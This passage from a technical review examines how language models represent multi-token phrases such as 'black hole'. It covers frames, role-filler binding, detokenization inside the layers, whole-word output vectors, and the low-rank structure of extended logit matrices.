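In the one comparison with an outside measure, Valois and colleagues steered nine models towards harmful compliance and counted the answers without refusal phrases. Frames had a larger effect than plain token vectors in eight of the nine models. This suggests that frames can steer models better, but the absence of a refusal phrase is weak evidence of how well frames represent a concept.

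Guidance also makes answers run long, because a token that ends the text seldom maximises a concept, and the text becomes incoherent when there are too many candidates. The researchers caution that WordNet's groupings may not match the model's own. They suggest that concepts calculated from the model's activations could be more precise but take more computation.

No other group seems to have published a direct test of frames, and Valois and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to objections like these. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the paper by Valois and colleagues among those that assume linear representations to justify a method, rather than those that test for them.

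### Role-filler binding

Another way to preserve order leads to claims that are easier to test, because it describes the hidden states. Zhang and McCoy take up tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s. These combine each piece of content, called a filler, with a vector for its position or function, called a role. The product of a filler f and a role r is the matrix f rᵀ, and the representation of a whole sequence is the sum

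Σ_i f_i r_iᵀ

Because 1 and 7 have different roles in "2, 1, 7" and "2, 7, 1", the two sequences get different sums.

Frames are a special case. If the roles for first and second position are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the fillers are the toy model's output vectors, then the sum for "black hole" is its frame, the matrix with columns (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). Other roles can mix the columns. With the roles (1, 0) and (1, 1), the first column becomes (0.5, 2), the sum of both words' vectors, and the second remains (−0.5, 1.5). Subtracting the second column from the first recovers the vector for "black". The fillers can always be recovered this way, by combining columns, if the roles are linearly independent.

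Zhang and McCoy learn the fillers and roles instead of taking the fillers from the output matrix. They also learn a linear map that compresses the sum to the length of the hidden state, then check how well the result matches the states of a real network. For small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six symbols, the fit accounted for 94% of the variance. When they replaced the true state with the fitted one, the network still gave the correct output 99.97% of the time.

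The language model experiments used sentences of one form, such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles. The fit accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the hidden state at the full stop in Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 13B and gpt-oss-20b. It accounted for more than 90% in three models trained to represent whole sentences.

Zhang and McCoy then tested whether the models use this structure. They gave OLMo 2 the text "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which it should complete with "actor". Replacing the hidden state at the right layer and position with the corresponding one from a sentence about a linguist changed the answer to "linguist". They also calculated a replacement from the difference between the fitted vectors for the two subjects, and it had almost exactly the same effect as the real state at every layer and position.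 Valois and colleagues have no comparable evidence that a model uses frames.

The sentences are so uniform, though, that 159 unrelated vectors, one for each word in each slot (77 subjects, 5 verbs and 77 objects), could fit at least as well as fillers and roles. Under binding, "actor" must also contribute the same filler as a subject and as an object. In an exploratory experiment that supports this, Zhang and McCoy left some combinations of word and role out of the fitting, and the model still approximated the sentences that contained them.

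Binding by itself still doesn't produce a concept of a black hole. The difference between the representations of "black hole" and "black coffee" is

(f_hole − f_coffee) r_2ᵀ

which is also the difference between "big hole" and "big coffee". Zhang and McCoy use this cancellation to explain why analogies work in their sentences, where the meaning of the whole follows from the words and their roles. It also means that no part of the sum is specific to the combination of "black" and "hole". To represent what is special about black holes, a model would need a filler for the whole phrase, and its layers would have to produce that filler from the two tokens.

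## How models assemble multi-token words inside their layers

A model that reads "black hole" starts with a separate input vector for each word and can first combine them at the position of "hole". Attention can bring in information from "black" there, and each layer's feed-forward network, which processes every position separately, can then respond to the combination. Researchers use the term "detokenization" for this process, in which the layers merge a word's tokens into one representation, usually at the last token. Most of the evidence comes from single words that take several tokens, but a few studies used names and idioms, which are more like "black hole".

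### Reading the whole word from its last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes real words from meaningless ones. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made non-words by shuffling the tokens among them, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier labelled the hidden state at the last token of each item as a word or non-word by comparing it with the four most similar states in a labelled set. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

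At the second-to-last token of longer words, the classifier reached only 61%. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model registers complete words, not just tokens that often occur together. But in a three-token word, the second token completes one familiar pair and the third completes another, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out frequent co-occurrence as the explanation.

Recovering the word itself is stronger evidence. The team took words that have their own token, split them artificially, as in "ca" and "ts" for "cats", and looked for the vocabulary token whose input vector best matched the hidden state at "ts". They used input vectors because output vectors score the next token, not the current one. At layer 15, the best match was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When a typo caused the split, the best match was the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases. Matches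 were worse in later layers, possibly because the state shifts towards predicting the next token.

A word without its own token has no embedding row to match, so the researchers tested whether the model could write the word out from its hidden state. They inserted the state at the word's last token into a new prompt, in place of a word the model had to repeat. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the tokens of the original word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked.

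Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a single vector that prompts a model to write out the name of a person, place or organisation from one hidden state. Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote about 65% of the names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences. The input vector of a name's last token, which contains nothing about the earlier tokens, already gave 33%, since a few names are a single token and a model might guess "Eiffel Tower" from "Tower". The layers account for the rise from 33% to 65%. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its number of tokens, so the model is more likely to have a compact representation of a famous name than of an obscure one.

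### What happens to the separate tokens

The individual tokens of a word become harder to read from a model's hidden states as the whole word becomes readable. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* using linear probes, simple classifiers that score every vocabulary token from a hidden state. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text to identify the token at the current position or a nearby one, then tested them on about 5,000 prompts about subjects that Llama 2 7B had learned about, such as "Star Wars". At "Wars", the probes' accuracy in identifying both "Star" and "Wars" fell quickly in the early layers. There was no such drop at "Star". The same thing happened at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and in Llama 3 8B.

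Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, but a failed linear probe shows only that the information is no longer in the form the probe was trained to detect. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the same model could often spell a word from a state at layers 5 to 7, where the fading was already well under way. The model may replace separate records of "Star" and "Wars" with a representation of the film, from which it can still recover the name.

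Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the effect to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. They scored a sequence higher if its tokens faded between layers 1 and 9, and lower if tokens outside the sequence faded too. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3 8B, which has a larger vocabulary, only about 5% of the sequences were words or names, though others were plausible phrases, such as "gold medalists". Fading is therefore too unreliable to show whether a model treats "black hole" as a unit.

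### Attention and feed-forward layers

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which scores the earlier positions and copies information mainly from those with high scores. In GPT-2's first layer, part of the score that "hole" gives to "black" depends only on their input vectors:

e_holeᵀ M e_black

Here M is a matrix of the head's weights, and the formula omits the normalisation. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, calculated this term for every pair of tokens without running the model on any text. For the second token "Jackson", one head gave the highest scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". For "iens", it gave the highest scores to "sap" and "Al", as in "sapiens" and "Aliens". Averaged over all second tokens, its scores ranked common first tokens above others with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance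 and 1 is a perfect ranking. Other terms give higher scores to nearby positions, so a "black" directly before "hole" gets more attention than one a page earlier.

These weights show where information can flow, but not what the model does with it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, from June 2026, tested this by copying the output of one component from one run of Llama 2 7B into another. For example, the model reassembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but does badly with "error" from "err" and "or". The second token is the same in both words, so information about which word it belongs to can reach its position only through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) from "poor" into "error" closed 53% of the gap between the two runs in how closely a late hidden state matched the one for the unsplit "poor". On an adapted measure, the same swap closed 51% of the gap for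 split words, but only 6% for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

Comparing "folder" and "food", both split after "fo", tests the role of the feed-forward network. Because the words share a first token, attention brings in nearly the same information for both, and copying its output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention thus supplies information about the first token, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the second token.

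Kaplan and colleagues had already found that removing a few feed-forward outputs can prevent a word from forming. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only the outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random outputs made little difference. This test is partly circular, because the researchers chose the outputs by the same kind of match they used to measure the result. In a second test that avoids this problem, they split country names and asked the model for the capital. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% without the matching outputs, and to 74% without the same number of random ones. The model evidently needs the assembled name to look up facts about the country.

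It is less clear whether the feed-forward layers retrieve stored words or compute new combinations. Kaplan and colleagues describe an inner lexicon from which the model retrieves words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* rejects discrete retrieval because the match with the unsplit word rose smoothly, from 0.78 to 0.95, as the feed-forward output of layer 1 was scaled up. But scaling up a retrieved vector would also have a gradual effect, so the result is consistent with both accounts. The match was 0.78 even with that output set to zero, so other layers also contribute.

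The paper found the same division of labour in twelve models. Models that encode relative positions by rotating vectors, as Llama does, did most of the assembly in one to five layers, while those with a learned vector for each absolute position took five to ten. The process can also fail. After the tokens "advance" and "d", Llama 2 7B predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word.

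All these split words also exist as single tokens, so the researchers had a state to compare them with. An idiom is closer to "black hole", since its parts are ordinary words and its meaning doesn't follow from them. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) compared the last hidden state of "That was a piece of cake" with that of "That was easy" in Gemma 2 2B. Their cosine similarity was about 0.6 by layer 4, while altered versions such as "a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45. The important attention between the idiom's tokens occurred in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5, mostly at the last token. Gomes used the rise in similarity to check that the test phrases were suitable, so it doesn't show how many idioms the model handles this way. But it suggests that a phrase with an unpredictable meaning can form about as early as a split word.

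### Adding hidden states

If attention and feed-forward layers help assemble a word from its tokens, the state for the whole word need not equal the sum of the states for its parts. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, compared whole-word states with these sums for 3,432 words that are single tokens but can also be split in two. They ran each piece through the model separately, added the two states, and fitted a rotation that aligned the sums with the whole-word states. For words left out of the fitting, they checked whether the rotated sum was closest to the state of the correct word.

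Sums did better than products or differences in all six models, but their success varied by model. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, they often identified the right word, even in late layers. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, they worked until near the final layer. In Llama 3 and 3.1, they worked moderately well for the input vectors but hardly at all after that. Sums also worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words such as "limit", which splits into "li" and "mit".

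When the models read both pieces together, sums worked well in Llama's middle layers too. This is weak evidence that models assemble words by addition, because one of the two states then comes from the last token, where the whole word may already have formed.

Morand and colleagues found that averaging the vectors of a name's tokens can help a model spell the name without representing well what the name refers to. Phi-2 wrote out 51% of the names when given the average of their tokens' input vectors, compared with 33% when given the last token's input vector. With the average, it sometimes got the order wrong, turning "ITALY" into "YALIT". Averaging the hidden states of a name's tokens also improved the spelling. But when the researchers trained a linear map from landmarks to their countries, the averages did worse than the last token's hidden state.

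### Evidence that composition is spread across layers

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) argue that models don't compose meaning at one particular depth. At a chosen layer, they merged the states of each word's tokens into one and let the remaining layers process the shortened sequence. They reason that merging should do little harm if the model has already formed a stable representation of each word. The table shows the percentage of previously correct answers that models got wrong after merging, in a task where they had to name the word that fits a definition.

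| Model | Merged state | At 1% of depth | At 25% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | average | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | last token only | 100.0 | 94.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 2B | average | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 2B | last token only | 98.5 | 88.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 3B | average | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3B | last token only | 14.9 | 17.9 | 5.3 |

In Llama and Qwen, averaging did most of its harm at the start, roughly as expected if detokenization happens early. But later merging should do less harm in any case, because fewer layers remain that could use the separate states. Gemma doesn't fit the pattern, since it lost more answers at 75% of its depth than at 25%.

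The last-token results are harder to reconcile with detokenization. If the state at the last token contained everything the model needed about a word, discarding the word's other states at 25% should have done almost no harm. But the damage in Llama and Gemma is too large to come only from lost information about words, because most words in a definition take one token, and for those the average and the last token are the same vector. One possible cause is the marker at the start of the text, on which many attention heads put much of their weight. If the merging combined this marker with the first word, keeping only the last token would remove the marker and could disrupt the whole model.

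A control experiment shows that word boundaries matter. In a fine-tuned Llama 3 3B, merging tokens by word at 25% of the model's depth gave an average accuracy of 69% across several methods, but merging random groups of tokens gave only 39%. Rescaling the merged vectors to their original lengths made almost no difference.

The studies also measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether someone can recover a word from the state at its last token, while Aljaafari and colleagues tested whether the model still works without the separate token states. Their findings can both be true, because the state at "hole" may represent a black hole while later layers still use the state at "black". For example, Morand and colleagues found that Phi-2 wrote out 93% of the names when it also had access to the original text, because it could copy the earlier tokens. Finding a word for a definition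 also requires combining many words, which may well take most of the model's layers even if each word forms early.

Merging whole phrases identified by a parser especially hurt performance on tasks that asked for a synonym or a more general term. This counts against the idea that models turn every grammatical phrase into a unit. But most phrases are ordinary combinations like "black coffee", and a model could still treat a fixed term like "black hole" as a unit.

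### Separating meaning from spelling

Besides a word's meaning, its hidden state may encode its spelling, its grammatical form and what is likely to come next, and all of these affect the distance between two states. To separate these kinds of information, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looks for attention heads that copy text in different ways. Suppose a model is repeating a phrase and is about to write "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". Some heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Others, which the paper calls concept induction heads, attend to the last token, "ane", where the state can represent the whole word.

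Disabling the concept heads in Llama 2 7B made it worse at translating words and finding synonyms, but not at copying text exactly. When the token heads were disabled instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it should have repeated word for word.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of these heads to filter hidden states. A head h reads from a state with a matrix V_h and writes its result with a matrix O_h. The concept lens adds up the products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

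L = Σ_h O_h V_h

The researchers ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", took the state at the word's last token and multiplied it by L. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, which should land closest to Beijing. The right word was nearest in 47% of cases with raw states and in 80% with the concept lens. A token lens, built from the token heads, similarly improved results on spelling and grammar analogies. Feucht and colleagues report on the project's website that accuracy on analogies such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing" rose from about 30% to about 80%.

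For most tasks, summing the matrices of all the heads worked less well, so the gain depends on choosing the right heads. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the lens's 4,096 directions didn't reduce accuracy. However, the candidates in each task were limited to the words in that task, which is easier than picking a word from the whole vocabulary, and all the results come from Llama 2 7B. Still, the results suggest that hidden states contain more regular relations between meanings than raw distances show, so a poor result with raw states is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

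### From the whole word back to its tokens

A representation of a whole word can exist before the model outputs any of its tokens. Feucht and colleagues tested this with words such as "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They copied the output of one attention head from a text that contained the word into a text that didn't, at the position just before "w". With some heads, this made "ax" more likely one step later, after "w". At the position they changed, though, the unembedding matrix could only score single tokens, such as "w".

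A model whose hidden state represents "black hole" as a single concept must still write the name one token at a time. Earlier work cited in the token erasure paper found neurons in late layers that seem to help turn words back into tokens. Such a neuron might respond to "st" and promote "rag" when the model is writing "straggler". The alternative is to add a row for the whole word to the output embedding matrix, as Kaplan and colleagues did using vectors derived from hidden states.

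## Output vectors for whole words and whole continuations

If the unembedding matrix had a row for "black hole", a model could generate the phrase in one step. That row would have to match the hidden states just before the phrase, but detokenization produces a state at "hole", once the model has processed the whole phrase. A method that starts from this state must therefore convert a representation of the phrase as input into a vector for predicting it as output.

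### Rows made from hidden states

Kaplan and colleagues learned this conversion from words that already have their own token. For each new word, they ran Llama 2 7B on the word and found the earliest layer where the model could repeat the whole word from the last token's state. They then ran the model on each vocabulary token by itself and fitted a rotation T from the states at that layer to the tokens' output vectors. Applying T to the new word's state gives a first version of its output vector, and a second rotation gives its input vector. Words that the model couldn't repeat from any layer kept their old tokens.

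The finished row is

u = T r + W T r

where the matrix W starts at zero and is the same for every new word. Kaplan and colleagues trained only W and a similar matrix for the input vectors, which took up to 30 minutes on one GPU. They froze all the original weights. For comparison, they also started from the average of each word's token vectors instead of T r. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct, in percent.

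| Text | Correct prediction | Original model | From averages | From hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | new words: the whole word | – | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| English Wikipedia | new words: the whole word or its first token | 32.2 | 17.8 | 28.4 |
| English Wikipedia | all words | 52.2 | 47.3 | 51.9 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | new words: the whole word | – | 11.7 | 40.2 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | new words: the whole word or its first token | 41.3 | 11.9 | 41.4 |
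| Arabic Wikipedia | all words | 53.5 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Output vectors made from hidden states worked much better than averaged ones, and in Arabic the averaged vectors ruined the model's predictions even for other words. This is more direct evidence against averaging than the human relatedness ratings, because it tests the vectors in the output layer. But the comparison also averaged the input vectors, which may have caused some of the damage.

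In English, the model often generated the first token of a newly added word instead of the single token for the whole word. Adding a row for "black hole" doesn't remove its original token sequence, so the two compete. In Arabic, the model nearly always generated the whole-word token. The new vocabulary also reduced the number of tokens in the texts by 10.5% to 14.5%.

### Rows computed from parts

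Researchers computed output vectors from parts before today's large models existed. In *Grounded Compositional Outputs for Adaptive Language Modeling*, Pappas, Mulcaire and Smith (2020) built a recurrent language model in which a separate network computes a word's vector from its spelling, the spellings of related words in WordNet and the spellings of the words in its definition. A small second network then turns that vector into an output vector. They trained the whole model from scratch. No parameter is specific to a single word, so the model can score words it never saw in training.

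On a standard set of news texts, its perplexity was 69.5, compared with 79.3 for the best earlier output layer and 90.8 for an ordinary table of vectors. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The advantage tended to be largest for rare words. Without WordNet the perplexity was 73.2, so sharing information between words with similar spellings accounted for more than half of the improvement over the best earlier layer. When Pappas and colleagues trained the model on news from 2007 and tested it on news from 2008 that contained unfamiliar words, its perplexity was 171, compared with 200 for a model with tied vectors. These experiments used only single words, but "black hole" has a dictionary definition too, and a vector computed from that definition wouldn't depend on the separate meanings of "black" and "hole".

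Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, instead changed the vocabulary of existing models. They removed the rows for forms such as "walked" and computed them from the row for "walk" and a shared past-tense vector. To get this vector, they averaged the difference between the two forms over all suitable verbs in the vocabulary. The logit of "walked" is then

(u_walk + u_past) · h(x)

and a separate past-tense vector does the same job at the input. This is the kind of addition that seemed promising for turning "crew" into "crews".

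Reif and colleagues first tested the computed input vectors by inserting each one into a prompt and checking whether Llama 3 8B output the intended word.

| Kind of word | Has its own token | Has no token of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 92% | 30% |
| Past-tense verbs | 71% | 9% |
| Capitalised words | 80% | 72% |
| Derived words, such as "walkable" | 31% | 0% |

The results improved after the first ten layers had processed the vectors, to 56% for plurals without their own token, for example, but were still only 3% for derived words without one. Addition therefore works best for regular changes that leave a word's meaning mostly intact. It also worked better in models with small English vocabularies than in those with large ones, where the model can learn each form separately.

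For the full language model, the team left out derived words and other words the model had failed to recognise. They trained only the shared vectors, on about 5 million tokens, to reproduce the original model's predictions. The method removed about 10,000 of Llama 3's rows and lowered its average score on nine benchmarks slightly, from 62.9 to 62.1. The largest drops were on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where the score fell from 66.5 to 58.2. Only these two benchmarks require an exact match with the right answer, so the computed output vectors may be less reliable when the model has to write specific words. The word-by-word test doesn't show whether this is true, because it used only input vectors.

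Shared vectors also restrict the predictions. The past-tense vector adds the same amount to the logit of every verb, so in every context

p(walked) × p(talk) = p(walk) × p(talked)

This is an exact case of the parallelogram problem from the jester example, though few sentences are likely to need high probabilities for both "walked" and "talk". A phrase like "black hole" has a different problem, because no regular change turns "black" into "black hole".

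### Phrases that join the vocabulary as the model runs

*Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary* (2024) trains a small transformer to compute a vector for any phrase from its tokens. Users can supply new phrases without retraining the model. The transformer receives the phrase without the surrounding text, so "black hole" gets the same vector in every sentence, just as an ordinary token does.

*zip2zip* (2025) expands the vocabulary as it processes text, using a file-compression algorithm that records new sequences of tokens as they occur. Once "black hole" has occurred, the model can usually read or write its next occurrence as a single unit. A two-layer transformer computes vectors for phrases of up to three tokens, and the system adds the output vectors to the unembedding matrix, so one softmax covers both tokens and phrases.

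The researchers trained the encoder together with small additions to the weights of Microsoft's Phi-3 models on 100 million tokens of text. They also trained a decoder to recover a phrase's tokens from its vector, and its error fell almost to zero. A single vector can therefore preserve the tokens and their order without the separate column that a frame has for each token. The method shortened texts by 20% to 60% but made the models' predictions worse.

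*zip2zip++* (Geng, Gentilini et al., 2026) attributes part of this loss to a conflict between the input and output vectors. The output vectors for "black", "black hole" and "black hole merger" need to be similar, because these candidates for the same position share a first token and the model scores them from the same hidden state. The input vector has to help predict what comes after the phrase, and "hole" may matter as much as "black" for that.

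The team trained separate encoders for input and output vectors in Phi-3.5-mini, then replaced either the first or the last token of a phrase with a random one and measured how far the vectors moved. Replacing the first token moved the output vector much more than replacing the last, whatever the length of the phrase. The input vector moved by similar amounts in both cases. Training started from the vector of the phrase's first token, which may have contributed to the output result, but the input vectors became about equally sensitive to both tokens despite that start.

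The chain rule predicts the same asymmetry, since the output vector for "black hole" should be u_black plus a correction that needn't resemble u_hole.

Geng and colleagues made several other changes, such as never merging digits. Across four models, the new version closed about half of the gap in quality between *zip2zip* and the unmodified models. They also changed how they measure predictions, because a model with a "black hole" unit can write the phrase in two ways. Its total probability is

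p(black hole as one unit) + p(black) × p(hole | black)

and a test that counts only one of these underestimates the model.

### Concepts as groups of tokens

Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, add concepts to a model's training without adding rows to its output matrix. They define a concept as a list of words that can replace one another in some context, such as "safety", "protection" and "security". Other language models helped to compile 9,061 of these lists. The probability of a concept c is the sum of its tokens' probabilities,

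p(c | x) = Σ_{v in c} p(v | x) / n_v

where n_v is the number of concepts that contain the token v. The usual training loss rewards only the word that came next. The additional loss also rewards its concept, so suitable synonyms gain probability as well.

Zheng and Shani trained small additions to the weights of nine models. For held-out words that the method covers, the probability of the correct word was 2.6 to 3.8 times as high as after ordinary further training. Synonyms also became more probable. But predictions over all text became slightly worse. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, perplexity was 19.3 instead of 17.9.

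The trained model still generates one token at a time from the same vocabulary. The training targets leave out synonyms that take several tokens, and Zheng and Shani leave multi-token words to future work. A concept here is a set of alternatives for one token position, so it could group "hole" with "pit" but can't join "black" and "hole" into one meaning.

### A matrix of texts and continuations

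A model's existing predictions may already behave as if every continuation had its own vector. To test this, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arrange the predictions in a table that they call the extended logit matrix. Each row stands for a preceding text h. Each column stands for a continuation, which consists of some further text f and one more token z. The entry is the logit of z after the model has read both h and f, with the average over the vocabulary subtracted:

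L(h; f, z) = log p(z | h, f) − (1/V) Σ_v log p(v | h, f)

For example, the row might be "At the centre of the galaxy sits a" and the column "black" followed by "hole". The entry measures how strongly the model predicts "hole" after "black" in that sentence.

If the matrix has rank d, every entry is an inner product of two vectors with d numbers each:

L(h; f, z) = φ(h) · ψ(f, z)

The vector φ(h) depends only on the preceding text, and ψ(f, z) depends only on the continuation. So "hole after black" would have a fixed vector, just as "hole" has a fixed row in the unembedding matrix. The single vector φ(h) would be enough to score every continuation in the table, however long.

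Golowich and colleagues tested OLMo 1B and 7B, a Llama and a Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters each, and Mamba 1.4B, which isn't a transformer. For their largest matrices, they took about 10,000 preceding texts of 50 to 200 characters and 10,000 continuing texts of up to 150 characters from Wikipedia. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full matrix would have about 10 trillion entries. They kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow each continuing text, which left about 5 billion entries.

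None of these matrices has an exactly low rank, so the question is how well a low-rank matrix can approximate them. The singular values, which measure the size of the successive patterns in a matrix, fell approximately as a power law:

σ_i ≈ C i^(−α)

The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo 7B and slightly above 0.5 for most of the matrices. When α is above 0.5, some fixed rank gives a chosen relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, whereas below 0.5 the rank needed for a good approximation grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. An untrained OLMo 1B had an exponent of 0.374, so training evidently creates the low-rank structure.

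These exponents also give a rough idea of the error at a given rank. If the power law held exactly for 10,000 singular values, the first 500 patterns would account for about 76% of the matrix's squared size in OLMo 7B and 42% in the untrained model, not counting the largest pattern, which the researchers excluded from the fit. The researchers also measured the error as the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the approximation's. Between ranks 5 and 500, this error fell roughly as a power law and was similar for matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries.

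In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), the same researchers measured the error in logits, using OLMo 2 1B with 4,000 preceding and 4,000 continuing texts of 1 to 20 tokens. The average absolute error was roughly proportional to d^(−0.1), where d is the rank. Going from rank 5 to rank 500 removes only about 37% of the error, and halving it requires a rank about 1,000 times as large. The error hardly changed when they used smaller parts of the matrix.

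This stability is the main reason to expect a similar result for the matrix covering all possible texts, which is far too large to compute. But an exponent of 0.536 is close to the threshold, and Golowich and colleagues note that the exponents tend to fall slightly as the matrices grow.

The matrices also contain few natural continuations, because the researchers chose the preceding and continuing texts independently. For example, a passage about an airfield might be followed by one about a vicar. If the model ignored the preceding text, all rows would be identical and the matrix would have rank 1. The low rank may therefore arise partly because the preceding text has little influence. This doesn't fully explain it, since a baseline that ignored the preceding text did worse than the low-rank approximations.

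A generation experiment is further evidence that preceding texts share a useful structure. Golowich and colleagues approximated a target text's row in OLMo 1B's matrix by a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 other texts. To continue the target, they gave the model each of those other texts followed by the words generated so far, and summed the resulting logits with the same weights. The model never received the target during generation.

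For 50 targets from Wikipedia, the resulting predictions over 15 tokens were closer to the model's normal predictions than those of a version limited to the last five tokens. One target began with a radio station licensed to Stuart, Oklahoma, and the continuation named the station's owner and another station whose programmes it was broadcasting. Choosing the weights using only next-token logits still gave a good first token, but later tokens were much worse.

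### Why the output layer doesn't explain the low rank

The softmax bottleneck limits the rank of the ordinary table of next-token logits, so it may seem to explain the extended matrix as well. Golowich and colleagues show that it doesn't, using a model whose hidden states have just one number. The logits after any text are then a fixed list v multiplied by that number. In the extended matrix, the entry for h, f and z is

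a(h, f) v_z

where a(h, f) is the number that the layers compute from the combined text. The output layer puts no restriction on how this number depends on h and f.

Suppose there are 1,000 preceding texts, each with one matching continuation, and the layers output 1 for a matching pair and 0 for any other. Then no row of the extended matrix is a linear combination of the other rows, so its rank is 1,000, even though the hidden state has only one number. The rank for continuations can therefore be low only if the layers respond to new tokens in a regular way.

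### One linear map per token

Golowich and colleagues prove that low rank is equivalent to a particular kind of regularity. A language model's extended matrices have rank at most d exactly when a simpler model can reproduce its predictions. The simpler model has a state x of d numbers, scores the next token with fixed output vectors, and then multiplies the state by a matrix that belongs to the chosen token. After "black", the new state is

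x′ = A_black x

(In the general version, the matrices and output vectors can also depend on the position in the text.)

In one direction of the proof, the state after any continuing text is the original x multiplied by a fixed series of matrices, so every later logit is a linear function of x. The other direction starts with d preceding texts whose rows can be combined to give the row of any text of the same length. Adding "black" to each text produces a longer text whose row is a combination of d rows for the new length. The coefficients of these combinations make up A_black.

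In this model, the logit of "hole" after "black" is

u_hole · (A_black x) = (A_blackᵀ u_hole) · x

where the superscript T means that the matrix is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped. The vector for "hole after black" is therefore A_blackᵀ u_hole. It can score "hole" from the state before "black", without computing the state in between.

The toy model fits this scheme. Its state changed from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) when it read "black", which is a rotation by 90 degrees. If "black" rotates every state in this way, then

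A_black = [0 −1; 1 0]

with a semicolon between the rows. The transposed matrix turns u_hole = (−0.5, 1.5) into (1.5, 0.5). Its inner product with the earlier state (2, 1) is 3.5, which is the logit that "hole" had after "black".

Adding u_black, the output vector for "black", to A_blackᵀ u_hole gives a single vector for the phrase "black hole". The table compares this vector with the plain sum u_black + u_hole. For the reverse order, we assume that reading "hole" swaps the two numbers of the state.

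| Phrase | Plain sum | Its score at (2, 1) | Sum using the token's map | Its score at (2, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black hole | (0.5, 2) | 3.0 | (2.5, 1) | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| hole black | (0.5, 2) | 3.0 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 0.03 |

The plain sum would give the right score for "black hole" only if reading "black" left the logit of "hole" unchanged, as it would if A_black were the identity matrix. The map accounts for the effect of the first word on the second, which the plain sum omits.

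The scores with the map still aren't log-probabilities, because the softmax after "black" has its own denominator, which isn't a linear function of x. This denominator is the same for all two-token phrases that start with "black", so the new vectors rank "black hole" and "black coffee" correctly. Comparing phrases with different first words also requires the denominators, which are included in the probabilities in the table.

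For longer phrases, the maps multiply. The vector for a token z after "black hole" is

A_blackᵀ A_holeᵀ u_z

and since the order of multiplication matters for most matrices, the order of the words does too.

### From the idealised model to a real one

The equivalence holds for matrices of exactly low rank, but those of real models are only approximately low-rank. In their second paper, Golowich and colleagues prove that an algorithm can efficiently learn an approximately low-rank model from its logits. But a useful guarantee requires the error to fall much faster with rank than the d^(−0.1) they measured. They also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on a story-writing model with 8 million parameters. Even with rank 4,000, a generated story about a baby bear included the incoherent sentence "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

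A literal version of the simpler model would also be very large. With a rank of 500 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one matrix per token already takes 25 billion numbers. So the token maps are better understood as a description of a model's predictions than as parts we could expect to find in its weights.

The vector φ(h) also differs from the model's final hidden state. When a transformer reads "black" and predicts "hole", its layers can use stored information from every earlier position, not just the last layer's output at one position. Because φ(h) has to predict the effect of all this information, a vector for "hole after black" can't be compared directly with a hidden state. The coordinates are arbitrary too, as they are for ordinary output vectors.

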